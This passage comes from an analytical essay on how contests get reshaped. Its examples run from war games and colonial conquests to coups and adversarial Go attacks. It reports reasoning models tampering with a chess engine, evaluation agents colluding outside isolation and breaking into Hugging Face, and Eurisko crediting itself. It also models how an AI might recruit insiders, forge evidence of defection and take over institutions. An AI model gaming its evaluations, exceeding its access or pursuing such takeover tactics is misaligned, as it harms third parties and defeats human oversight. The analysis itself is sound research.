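The Traveller organisers let Lenat's first win stand and changed the next contest, but the US Joint Forces Command changed Millennium Challenge 2002 while it was under way. This war game, held in the summer of 2002, cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf, against Blue, which represented the United States. General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters beforehand that the game was free play and that Red could win.

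Van Riper expected Blue to strike first, so he attacked as its fleet approached. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to keep Blue from intercepting them, and overwhelmed the ships' defences with missiles and small boats. Accounts differ on whether he sank 16 ships or 19, including the aircraft carrier. The controllers then refloated the fleet and resumed the exercise. Van Riper later said they had ordered him to leave air defences where Blue could destroy them, and forbidden him to shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up command of Red partway through, and Blue won.

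US Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report on the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game that the controllers constrained Red's play until they had scripted the end state, which ensured a Blue victory. This gives some support to the popular claim that the American military lost to a clever outsider and then rigged the game to hide it. But the command also had an ordinary reason to refloat the ships, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise landings in the live part of the exercise and could not do so if the fleet stayed sunk. The sinkings themselves show less than many people assume, since they depended on how the software represented missiles and defences.

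Red was the smaller side and, judging by this exercise, the more capable one. Van Riper followed the existing rules, since surprise attacks are normal in war. The controllers then changed the rules in the larger side's favor. This restored the result that a count of ships would have predicted, but made the exercise nearly useless as a test of that prediction.

### Acting outside the rules

Eurisko also produced an early case of cheating. Lenat noticed that the score of one new rule of thumb kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. According to Johnson, the rule searched for the most valuable new concepts in the program and listed itself as their creator. This happened without planning, because Eurisko varied its rules and kept those with high scores, including one that raised its score without doing the work. Eurisko also had little grasp of its own workings. Lenat reports in *EURISKO*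 (1983) that the program's changes to its own control code always caused bugs.

Language models have since done something similar with chess. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, asked models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. With that access, a model could win by altering the chess program instead of playing legal moves. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, interfered with the program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to do so in about 37 per cent of games and succeeded in about 6 per cent. Older models did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

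If a rating system counted those successes as wins, o1-preview's 6 per cent score would give it a rating of about 3070, higher than any person has ever reached. This assumes the engine had the rating of 3549 that titotal gave for Stockfish 14. The model's rating would summarise the results correctly, but it would be useless for predicting the next honest game, because the model had no real chance of beating the engine on the board.

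The same problem now affects measurements of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differed only in how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, such as whether it counted them as failures or successes. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the two higher figures would be doubtful even without the cheating.

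None of these scores separates how well a system does a task from how often it does something else instead. A score that counts cheating as success overstates how well the system will do under supervision, while one that counts cheating as failure may understate how well it will do when nobody enforces the rules.

While OpenAI was running a cyber-security evaluation in July 2026, its agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) cheated by breaking into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from an effort to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the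 test's answers.

These findings establish that some systems will leave the contest when they can, at least under test conditions. They are much weaker evidence of planning. The agents at Hugging Face coordinated on a large scale, but for a narrow purpose connected with the test they were taking, and METR's account gives no sign of a plan that extended beyond it. A system that earned high scores in training by tampering may tamper again out of something closer to habit than foresight, as Eurisko's useless rule shows on a small scale. In Palisade's experiment, a model might also have read an instruction to win as permission to win by any means. The models were also much weaker at chess than their opponent, so the experiment is evidence about players with no hope of winning by normal play, and only indirectly about players who are already winning.

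### What referees can undo

One objection is that referees and rule-makers can undo such changes. A chess arbiter can declare a cheat's game lost, a laboratory can throw out a test result, and a legislature can close a loophole. The Traveller organisers could go further and stop holding the tournament. On this view, if rule-makers can always restore the original contest, forecasts based on it should hold in the end.

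How well a referee deters cheating depends partly on what the player has to lose. Suppose a player wins with probability p if it plays honestly. If it cheats, the referee catches it with probability c and it loses; otherwise it wins. Cheating raises its chance of winning only if 1 − c is greater than p. A player with a 95 per cent chance of winning honestly should therefore do so unless the referee misses more than 95 per cent of cheats. A player with no chance of winning honestly gains by cheating whenever the referee is less than perfect, because it would have lost anyway. Deterring that player requires a penalty worse than losing. An abler side therefore has most reason to cheat when a handicap or an unfavourable arena has removed its advantage.

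A referee also has to notice a breach of the rules in time to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not identify its own agents as the likely culprits until 20 July. By then it could discard the agents' scores, but it was too late to prevent the break-in.

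## Turning the other side's resources and allies

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also using another company's computers for their own purposes. Force-ratio models leave this out because they assume that ownership doesn't change, but soldiers, generals, bankers and allied cities can all withdraw or change sides.

### Why a defector counts twice

Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 10,000 of equal quality. If the smaller side can only persuade enemy soldiers to go home, 9,000 of them, or 90 per cent, must leave before the fight is even. If it can persuade them to change sides, 4,500 are enough to leave 5,500 on each side, because each defector takes one soldier from the larger side and adds one to the smaller.

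In general, let the smaller side have a soldiers and the larger side b, and let f be the share of the larger side that defects. The sides are equal when

a + fb = (1 − f)b, which gives f = (1 − a/b)/2.

The share that would have to stand aside is 1 − a/b, exactly twice as much.

| Starting odds | Share that must stand aside | Share that must change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 to 1 | 75% | 37.5% |
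| 10 to 1 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 49.5% |

However bad the odds, the smaller side can match its enemy's numbers by winning over no more than half of the enemy's army, because each defector also reduces the enemy's strength by one. Outsiders who join add only to the smaller side, so a force of 1,000 facing 10,000 would need 9,000 of them.

The first defectors make the most difference. When 1,000 soldiers face 10,000, the larger side has 100 times the fighting strength under the square law. If 1,000 of its soldiers defect, 2,000 face 9,000, and the ratio of strengths falls to about 20 to 1. Another 1,000 defections bring it down to about 7 to 1.

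Better fighting reduces the number of defectors needed, but not by much. Suppose each of the 1,000 does four times as much damage as an enemy soldier, and enemy fire falls evenly on them and on any defectors. They then need 38 per cent of the enemy to change sides instead of 45, a reduction of about 660 defectors. At these odds, a more capable side may therefore gain more by improving its recruiting than by improving its shooting.

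### Plassey

On 23 June 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company led about 3,100 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against the army of Siraj ud-Daulah, the Nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Clive put the Nawab's army at about 15,000 cavalry and 35,000 infantry, which outnumbered his own by 16 to 1. If the troops on both sides were equally good, he needed 94 per cent of the Nawab's men to stand aside, or 47 per cent to change sides, to make the two forces equal.

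Mir Jafar, the Nawab's paymaster and former commander-in-chief, had signed a secret treaty with the Company, which promised to put him on the throne. He and two fellow plotters commanded roughly three-quarters of the Nawab's army that day, and they kept their troops out of the battle. About 12,000 men under two loyal commanders fought, along with some 50 French gunners, and they still outnumbered Clive's force 4 to 1. By the square law, each of Clive's men would have had to be about 15 times as effective as one of theirs.

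The battle did not last long enough to test that. A rainstorm soaked the Nawab's gunpowder, while the Company kept its own dry under tarpaulins. A loyal commander charged, thinking the Company's guns were wet too, and was mortally wounded. Rai Durlabh, one of the plotters, then advised the Nawab to pull his army back and leave for his capital, which he did. The Company attacked the retreating troops and won, with 27 of its men killed and 50 wounded. A headcount would not include Rai Durlabh's advice, which may have helped the Company more than his holding back soldiers did.

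Seven years later, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops beat 40,000, apparently without a bargain like Mir Jafar's. They lost more than 800 men killed, wounded or missing. The Company could therefore win when outnumbered nearly 6 to 1. It could probably overcome the 4 to 1 that remained at Plassey, but it may not have been able to overcome 16 to 1.

Accounts differ on who recruited whom. Clive wrote that the Nawab's officers had approached the Company. The historian William Dalrymple reports that the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who feared for their wealth under Siraj, offered the Company more than £4 million. In other accounts, the Company formed the plot because it was afraid of being outnumbered. The Company was the smaller side and, judging by Buxar, the better one in battle. But if the plot began at court, the Company gained its allies more through the Nawab's unpopularity than through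 Clive's skill at recruiting them.

The plot was also fragile. Omichund, a merchant who knew of it, threatened to expose it unless he received 3 million rupees. Clive showed him a false treaty on red paper that promised him the money and bore the British admiral's forged signature. The real treaty, on white paper, left Omichund out. Mir Jafar promised the Nawab that he would not join the British. Two days before the battle, 13 of the 20 officers at Clive's council of war, including Clive, opposed an immediate attack. Clive changed his mind about an hour later, although he still did not know what Mir Jafar would do.

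### The conquest of Mexico

When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards. Estimates of his local allies run from 50,000 to 200,000, so the Spaniards made up less than 3 per cent of the army.

Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state of perhaps 300,000 people that the Aztec Empire surrounded but had not conquered. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards on their arrival in 1519, then allied with them. They count once in the arithmetic above because they had never belonged to the Aztec side. The people of Tetzcoco who went over to Cortés count twice, since their city had been one of the empire's three founding partners.

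The Spaniards were vulnerable without enough allies. In the summer of 1520, the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, drove them out of the city and killed or captured around a thousand of them, along with some 4,000 of their Tlaxcaltec allies. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could have destroyed them but kept to the alliance.

A well-known Spanish saying is that the Indians carried out the conquest and the Spaniards carried out independence. On that view, Tlaxcala was fighting its own war against an old enemy, with useful help from foreigners. The surviving Spanish accounts are a poor guide here because, as Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, they recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed native people as childlike. Writers with that purpose had good reason to exaggerate Cortés's cunning and say little about what his allies wanted.

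If the allies count as part of his army, Cortés may not have been badly outnumbered at the siege, and a force-ratio model would have forecast that battle reasonably well. A forecast for 1519 would have failed because it would have compared a few hundred Spaniards with an empire and assumed that everyone else's allegiances would stay the same.

### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, drew on this history in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was replying to a view he had heard from other people who study AI risk, that nothing could take over the world unless it started with more power than everyone else combined or grew much faster than everyone else for a while. This view applies a force-ratio model to the whole world and assumes that ownership of resources is fixed.

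Kokotajlo offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Cortés conquered the Aztecs, and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. All three had local people fighting for them. Kokotajlo thought that modest advantages in technology and strategy had let each of them take control of far larger populations. He warned that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

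Disease explains only part of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed huge numbers of people before and during the siege. But it also hit the allies, and killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcaltec ruler who had done much to bring about the alliance. An epidemic that kills the same share of Mexica and Tlaxcaltecs leaves the odds between them unchanged, though it does help the Spaniards, most of whom were immune, take control of what remains. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of forecasts about what further reading would show, Kokotajlo expected to find that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and setting off a civil war, which would have made it easier to find allies. Disease does not explain Afonso's success, since the people around the Indian Ocean were not dying of European infections.

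The allies' own aims are a more serious problem for the analogy. If Tlaxcala was using Cortés, the case shows a large coalition beating an empire, which is consistent with a force-ratio model. Kokotajlo can reply that the coalition ended up working for Cortés, who soon sent native armies against neighbouring states. Spain eventually ruled the country, though Tlaxcala had got the victory it wanted. This is evidence that a small partner can come to dominate an alliance. It is less clear that Cortés planned this, or that an ally who knew this history would let it happen again.

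The conquistadors' success is evidence that ownership of resources can change quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how far intelligence alone can bring that about. There is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses, ships and some experience of earlier conquests, and they arrived in places where many people already wanted to fight the dominant power.

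### Coups and what officers expect

Coup leaders often begin with few reliable troops, so by the formula they would need about half of the army to join them. Singh (2017), in *Seizing Power*, argues that counting troops is the wrong way to forecast the result. He treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each player mainly wants to do what the others do. Most officers care less about who governs than about avoiding the losing side. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarizes his point, officers on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and a wrong guess is extremely dangerous.

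Suppose an officer thinks that backing a failed coup would be three times as bad for him as opposing a successful one. He should join a coup only if he thinks its chance of success is above 75 per cent. That chance depends on how many other officers join, and they are all making the same calculation about him.

An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots shows how little the balance of force may matter. Ten commanders have equal forces. The first will rebel whatever happens, the second will join once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up rebelling. But if the second commander also waits for two others, the first rebels alone and loses, even though the army and the other nine commanders are the same.

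The first commander can still win if he announces on the radio that two colleagues have joined him, and the others believe it. The second and third commanders then join, making three real rebels, which is enough for the fourth to join, and so on. Singh calls this *making a fact*. Australian Outlook's review of his book describes a successful plotter as someone who bluffs senior officers into believing that most of the army has already switched sides. A public broadcast works better than a series of private messages because each listener knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Controlling the radio station, like controlling an agenda, lets one person shape everyone else's choice.

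Singh divides coups in many countries by whether top, middle-ranking or junior members of the forces launched them, and finds that the success rate rises with the plotters' rank. This fits his theory, because generals can call a meeting of other generals and give orders that look routine, while sergeants have to seize a building before anyone will listen to them. But high rank does not guarantee success, as his case of the Soviet coup of August 1991 shows. Its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they nominally commanded almost all the force in the country, but the coup collapsed within three days.

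Coup success rates are hard to interpret because plotters choose when to strike. According to Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, they move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the overall success rate of about one in two measures how much risk they will accept. If generals have more to lose than sergeants, they will wait for better odds and succeed more often, even if rank itself gives them no advantage. Capozza nevertheless agrees with Singh about force. In his model, extra numbers add nothing by themselves, and he finds that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often.

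A fixed-contest model therefore understates the chances of a small group that is good at managing expectations. It is harder to tell whether such a group is the abler side, because a general's rank gives him the means to shape expectations whether or not he is good at it.

### When third parties turn on the best player

Third parties can also combine against the more capable side. In a *truel*, or three-way duel, suppose A hits with 90 per cent of shots, B with 80 per cent and C with 70 per cent. All three fire at once, as in the version Kilgour studied in *The simultaneous truel*. Each aims at the better shot of its two rivals, so A shoots at B, while B and C both shoot at A.

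A survives the first round only if both shots at A miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. B survives if A misses, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Nobody shoots at C, who always survives. If the survivors keep shooting until at most one is left, C is the sole survivor 87 per cent of the time, B 2 per cent and A under 2 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent or so, the last two kill each other. Yet A would be the favourite in a duel against either rival, and a rating system built from duels would rank A first.

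The result depends on the rivals knowing who shoots best. If each player picks a target by tossing a coin, A survives the first round 39 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent and C 33 per cent, so the better shots are again more likely to survive. A more skilled side with several rivals therefore has good reason to appear less skilled than it is.

The result also depends on the three shooters having similar skill. If B hits with only 20 per cent of shots and C with 10, A survives the first round 72 per cent of the time even though both aim at A. A large enough lead in skill makes a coalition of two harmless, although one of twenty might still be dangerous.

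In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral studied a version of the three-person duel where chance decides who shoots next. Players with accuracies of 100, 80 and 50 per cent win 29, 35 and 36 per cent of the time, in reverse order of skill. They then changed the game so that a hit converts a rival to the shooter's opinion instead of eliminating them, and the game ends when all three agree. With the same accuracies, the chances of winning become 39, 38 and 23 per cent. Rivals still target the best player most, but each one that player converts then argues for the same opinion. At least in this small model, the best player gains more from converting rivals than from eliminating them.

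In Mexico, the Aztec Empire was the strongest power, and its neighbours directed their attacks at it. The Spaniards seemed weaker than both the Aztecs and Tlaxcala, and were attacked less than they would have been if Tlaxcala had foreseen the next thirty years. After 1521 the Spaniards were the strongest, but by then no comparable coalition was left to oppose them.

### AI systems as persuaders

Most of these cases depended on one person persuading another. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Other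 participants chatted with an AI about something neutral, as a baseline. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Shift in views they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

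The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat them, even though they chose the policies to debate. Coaching did not help much. After 43 of them had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, its lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, measured within each experiment.

Holding the AI to human speed and message length had a much bigger effect, as a slower clock did in odds chess. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI's advantage in these experiments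 seems to come from supplying a lot of material quickly, and a rule about message length would remove most of that advantage.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the baseline, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

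### From persuading individuals to turning institutions

Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. This doesn't show that an AI outnumbered 10 to 1 could win by persuasion, even though 48 per cent is above the 45 per cent threshold in the defection formula. The participants gave up nothing by changing their answer, whereas Mir Jafar risked his life and had a throne to gain. They were also strangers who had agreed to the conversation. An AI would have to reach the people it wanted to turn, many of whom work behind access controls and with colleagues they trust more than a chatbot.

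Institutions are harder to turn than individuals partly because someone may report the attempt. Suppose each person approached joins with probability j, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. The chance of recruiting k people before anyone reports an approach is (j/(j + r))^k. In the table, r is 10 per cent.

| Insiders needed | If 20% join | If 40% join |
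|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 13% | 33% |
| 10 | 2% | 11% |

Being twice as persuasive helps only a little if one insider is enough, but it makes recruiting ten about six times as likely, though still unlikely. An abler side would therefore look for one person whose help is enough, and a careful institution would make sure that no such person exists. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but in a coup each recruit makes the next one easier to win over, and a believable announcement can bring in officers whom nobody has approached.

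Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not test that second route. Each participant talked to one partner about one policy, and none had to guess what anyone else would do. An AI could perhaps turn officers with forged evidence that their colleagues had already defected, without changing anybody's opinion of the government, but the officers could telephone one another to check. Even an institution that did come over would have to stay loyal, especially if the AI needed people to supply its power and hardware, and nearly all of the measured change in opinion was gone within a year.

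## When the opponent also chooses, and when skill has a ceiling

Most of the calculations so far let only one side choose the contest. A fixed-contest model may overstate the more skilled side's advantage when the opponent can also choose, or when skill has a *ceiling*, a level of performance beyond which more skill doesn't help.

### Adding battlefields

A side that cannot win the existing battles may do better by starting more of them. The standard model of this is the Colonel Blotto game from the first section, in which whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. Here there are n battlefields of equal value, and each player's payoff is the share they win. Any predictable plan would lose to an opponent who guessed it, so both players have to randomise, which makes the game hard to solve. According to Paarporn and Marden, the French mathematician Émile Borel described the game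 in 1921, and the economist Brian Roberson solved it in 2006 for unequal armies on three or more battlefields.

The two players are equally skilled, so the solution describes only the effect of army size. Let n be the number of battlefields and r the smaller army divided by the larger. If r is 2/n or more, the smaller side can expect to win r/2 of the battlefields. For r between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, *Errata* (Roberson, 2010), which corrects the original paper, gives the smaller side's expected share as 2/n − 2/(n²r). If r is below 1/n, the larger side can send more troops to every battlefield than the smaller side has in total, and win them all. At exactly 1/n, it can only match that total on every battlefield, so the result depends on who wins ties. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, warn that the tie rule needs care when armies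 are this unequal.

Suppose 20 troops face 100, so that r is 0.2, and the larger side wins ties.

| Battlefields | Smaller side's expected share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 8.2% |
| 8 | 9.4% |
| 10 or more | 10% |

With five battlefields, the larger side sends 20 troops to each and cannot lose. With ten, it can send only 10 to each on average, and its best plan is to vary the number on each battlefield between 0 and 20. The smaller side picks two battlefields at random and splits its 20 troops randomly between them. Each of those two fights is even, so it expects to win one battlefield in ten, and adding an eleventh does not raise that share.

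*Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which both players can add battlefields before the fighting starts. The smaller side adds some if the armies are unequal enough, and the larger side never does. Inequality matters because, under Roberson's formulas, an army half the size of its enemy already gets the full r/2 with four battlefields, so it has no reason to open a fifth.

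A more skilled side can face the same problem if skill multiplies resources. If both sides have 100 troops but one side's troops are each five times as effective, r is again 0.2 and the less skilled side gains by widening the contest. A model that fixed the number of battlefields at five would then overstate the more skilled side's share by 10 percentage points. This assumes that the more skilled side values the new battlefields as much as the old ones. If losing them does it no harm, the less skilled side gains nothing by opening them.

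Holding ten per cent of the battlefields loses the contest if the winner is whoever holds most of them, but it matters far more if a single success is enough. In the variant from the first section, where budgets need balance only on average, the smaller side would then aim everything at one battlefield while the larger side had to guard all ten. The smaller side would have an average of 20 troops there against the larger side's 10, and would win 75 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent with 20 battlefields. The smaller side therefore gains most from extra battlefields when it can also set the winning condition.

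### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent can look for the situations that the abler side handles worst, instead of spreading that side thin. The clearest evidence comes from Go, in which players place stones on a grid to enclose territory and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program by the American computer scientist David Wu, plays far better than any person. Like Leela, it learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search.

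In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker began with random play and practised against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones that searched more deeply. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

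Training the first attacker took about 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. KataGo does not detect the danger to the group until it is too late.

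The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the second attacker won 97.3 per cent of games against the unmodified KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which is already enough for superhuman play. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, the attacker still won 72 per cent. In Elo's formula, 97.3 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 620 points over KataGo, yet most amateurs can beat the attacker. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat those amateurs. If Go were as free of such circles near the top as the spinning-top picture suggests, KataGo should have been safe from an opponent that weak.

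The attacker followed the rules of Go, so it did not choose the game in the sense of changing its rules. KataGo's rating still overstated its chances against the attacker, because the rating came from games against opponents who weren't looking for its blind spots. The attack was possible because the attacker could practise as much as it liked against an exact copy of KataGo, and the copy did not learn from its defeats. Such practice matters less once somebody has found the weakness, since human experts have copied the ring strategy by hand and beaten several top programs with it.

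### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, Wu began repairing KataGo by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and tried two others. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which Wu suspected of judging groups of stones too locally, with a vision transformer, a design first used for images.

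After each repair, the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program. The table compares these attackers' results with the original results. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, a non-profit where several of the researchers worked.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
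| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with newer attacks added to its training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers were different, so the rise from 27 to 56 per cent does not show that KataGo got worse. The repairs made attacks require more computing, and they worked well against attacks that the defender had already faced. The repaired KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and the nine-round defender beat each earlier attacker more than 95 per cent of the time. The order of training seems to decide the outcome. The side that trains last usually wins, and when that side is the attacker, it often uses a small fraction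 of the defender's computing.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why practice on rings had not fixed the weakness. Rings differ in size, in how much empty space they enclose, in how close the stones inside are to capture, and in many other ways. These features combine into an enormous number of situations, and an attacker needs to find only one kind that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. Ordinary games contain so few rings that KataGo learns little about them from self-play, and what it learns from other fights does not transfer well.

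Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. An attacker that induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. The trick depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position. Wu guesses that KataGo had often seen the same shape in games where the rule made no difference, and failed to learn the rare order of moves in which the rule matters.

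It is unclear whether the newest programs still have these weaknesses. KataGo's training website announced stronger networks in March and April 2026 without mentioning ring attacks. The site also warns that its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after starting each game with two extra stones. Some analysts had thought he might need six. The handicap gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start, but that estimate came from a model of play between equals. Shin had put his own chance at about 10 per cent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). If that had been his chance in each game, he would have won the match less than 3 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent chance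 in each game, he would still win the match more than one time in five, so his victory doesn't show that he is KataGo's equal at this handicap. Shin said he could not be confident of beating it consistently.

Shin had studied KataGo for months, and the reports describe strong ordinary play rather than a trick. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says he steered the second game into a known 53-move sequence that settled a quarter of the board within about five minutes. That left KataGo less room to outplay him, much as trading pieces limited the engine in odds chess. He did not always simplify, though. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he later cut KataGo's central group in two, a risk he would not have taken if he had been short of time.

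### Games in which more skill wins nothing

In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes can always force a draw. Two careful adults will therefore draw every game, and so will a careful adult and a superhuman AI. A perfect player who meets someone who blunders away one game in ten scores 55 per cent, equivalent to a 35-point rating lead. A more intelligent player could raise that figure only by inducing more blunders. Draughts has the same ceiling in principle, since a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that correct play by both sides leads to a draw. But it has about 500 billion billion positions, so people still make mistakes often enough for skill to matter.

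Some chess positions also have a ceiling, even though nobody has solved chess. In a *fortress*, the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the other side cannot break through. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White has extra pieces but the game is an obvious draw to a human player. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. A commenter explains that fortresses are rare and that code to detect them has not won enough games to be worth adding. The post concludes that an engine can crush every human without understanding every position better than they do. For an outmatched player, the practical difficulty is reaching a fortress before losing.

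Chance creates another kind of ceiling. Suppose chance decides 40 per cent of games, half of them in each player's favour, and skill decides the rest. A player who wins every game decided by skill wins only 20 + 60 = 80 per cent overall. Elo's formula converts that score into a lead of about 240 points, however large the true gap in skill is.

| True gap in skill | Score if skill settles every game | Score if chance settles 40% | Gap that this score suggests |
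|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 66% | 112 |
| 400 | 91% | 75% | 187 |
| 800 | 99% | 79% | 234 |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 80% | 241 |

A forecaster who used the true rating gap from a game of pure skill to predict results in a game with chance would badly overstate the stronger player's chances. Ratings from the game with chance would do better, but would still be wrong for players who seldom meet. Suppose A is 400 true points above B, and B is 400 above C. In the game with chance, A scores 75 per cent against B, and B scores 75 per cent against C. Elo's formula multiplies the odds and gives A 90 per cent against C, but the real figure is 79 per cent.

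An opponent who is far behind should therefore look for a game that depends heavily on luck. The opponent in the earlier example, with an 800-point deficit, could raise its expected score from 1 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent by choosing among ten arenas of pure skill. A single arena where chance decides 40 per cent of games would raise it to 21 per cent.

The more skilled side can respond by playing more games. A player who wins 80 per cent of single games wins a best-of-eleven match 99 per cent of the time. The ceiling on a single game therefore matters most when the contest happens only once, such as a coup or an invasion, or when one defeat is final.

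### What chaos does to planning

In a *chaotic* system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so small measurement errors eventually ruin a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every day. To see ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, she needs measurements about a thousand times as precise, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To see twenty days further, she needs them about a million times as precise. A more intelligent forecaster could get more out of the same measurements, but past some point she would need better instruments, which take money and time.

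This limits what an abler side gains from planning further ahead than its opponent. If the abler side can predict 20 days ahead and its opponent 10, the abler side has an advantage in any plan that takes up to 20 days, but neither can predict what will happen in a year. The ceiling applies to prediction, though, and a side can often win without predicting much. A general who cannot forecast next month's weather can pack for both rain and snow. Someone who can keep adjusting a system may also hold it near a desired state without being able to predict where it would otherwise have gone, as a cyclist keeps a bicycle upright.

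### Positions that no amount of intelligence can win

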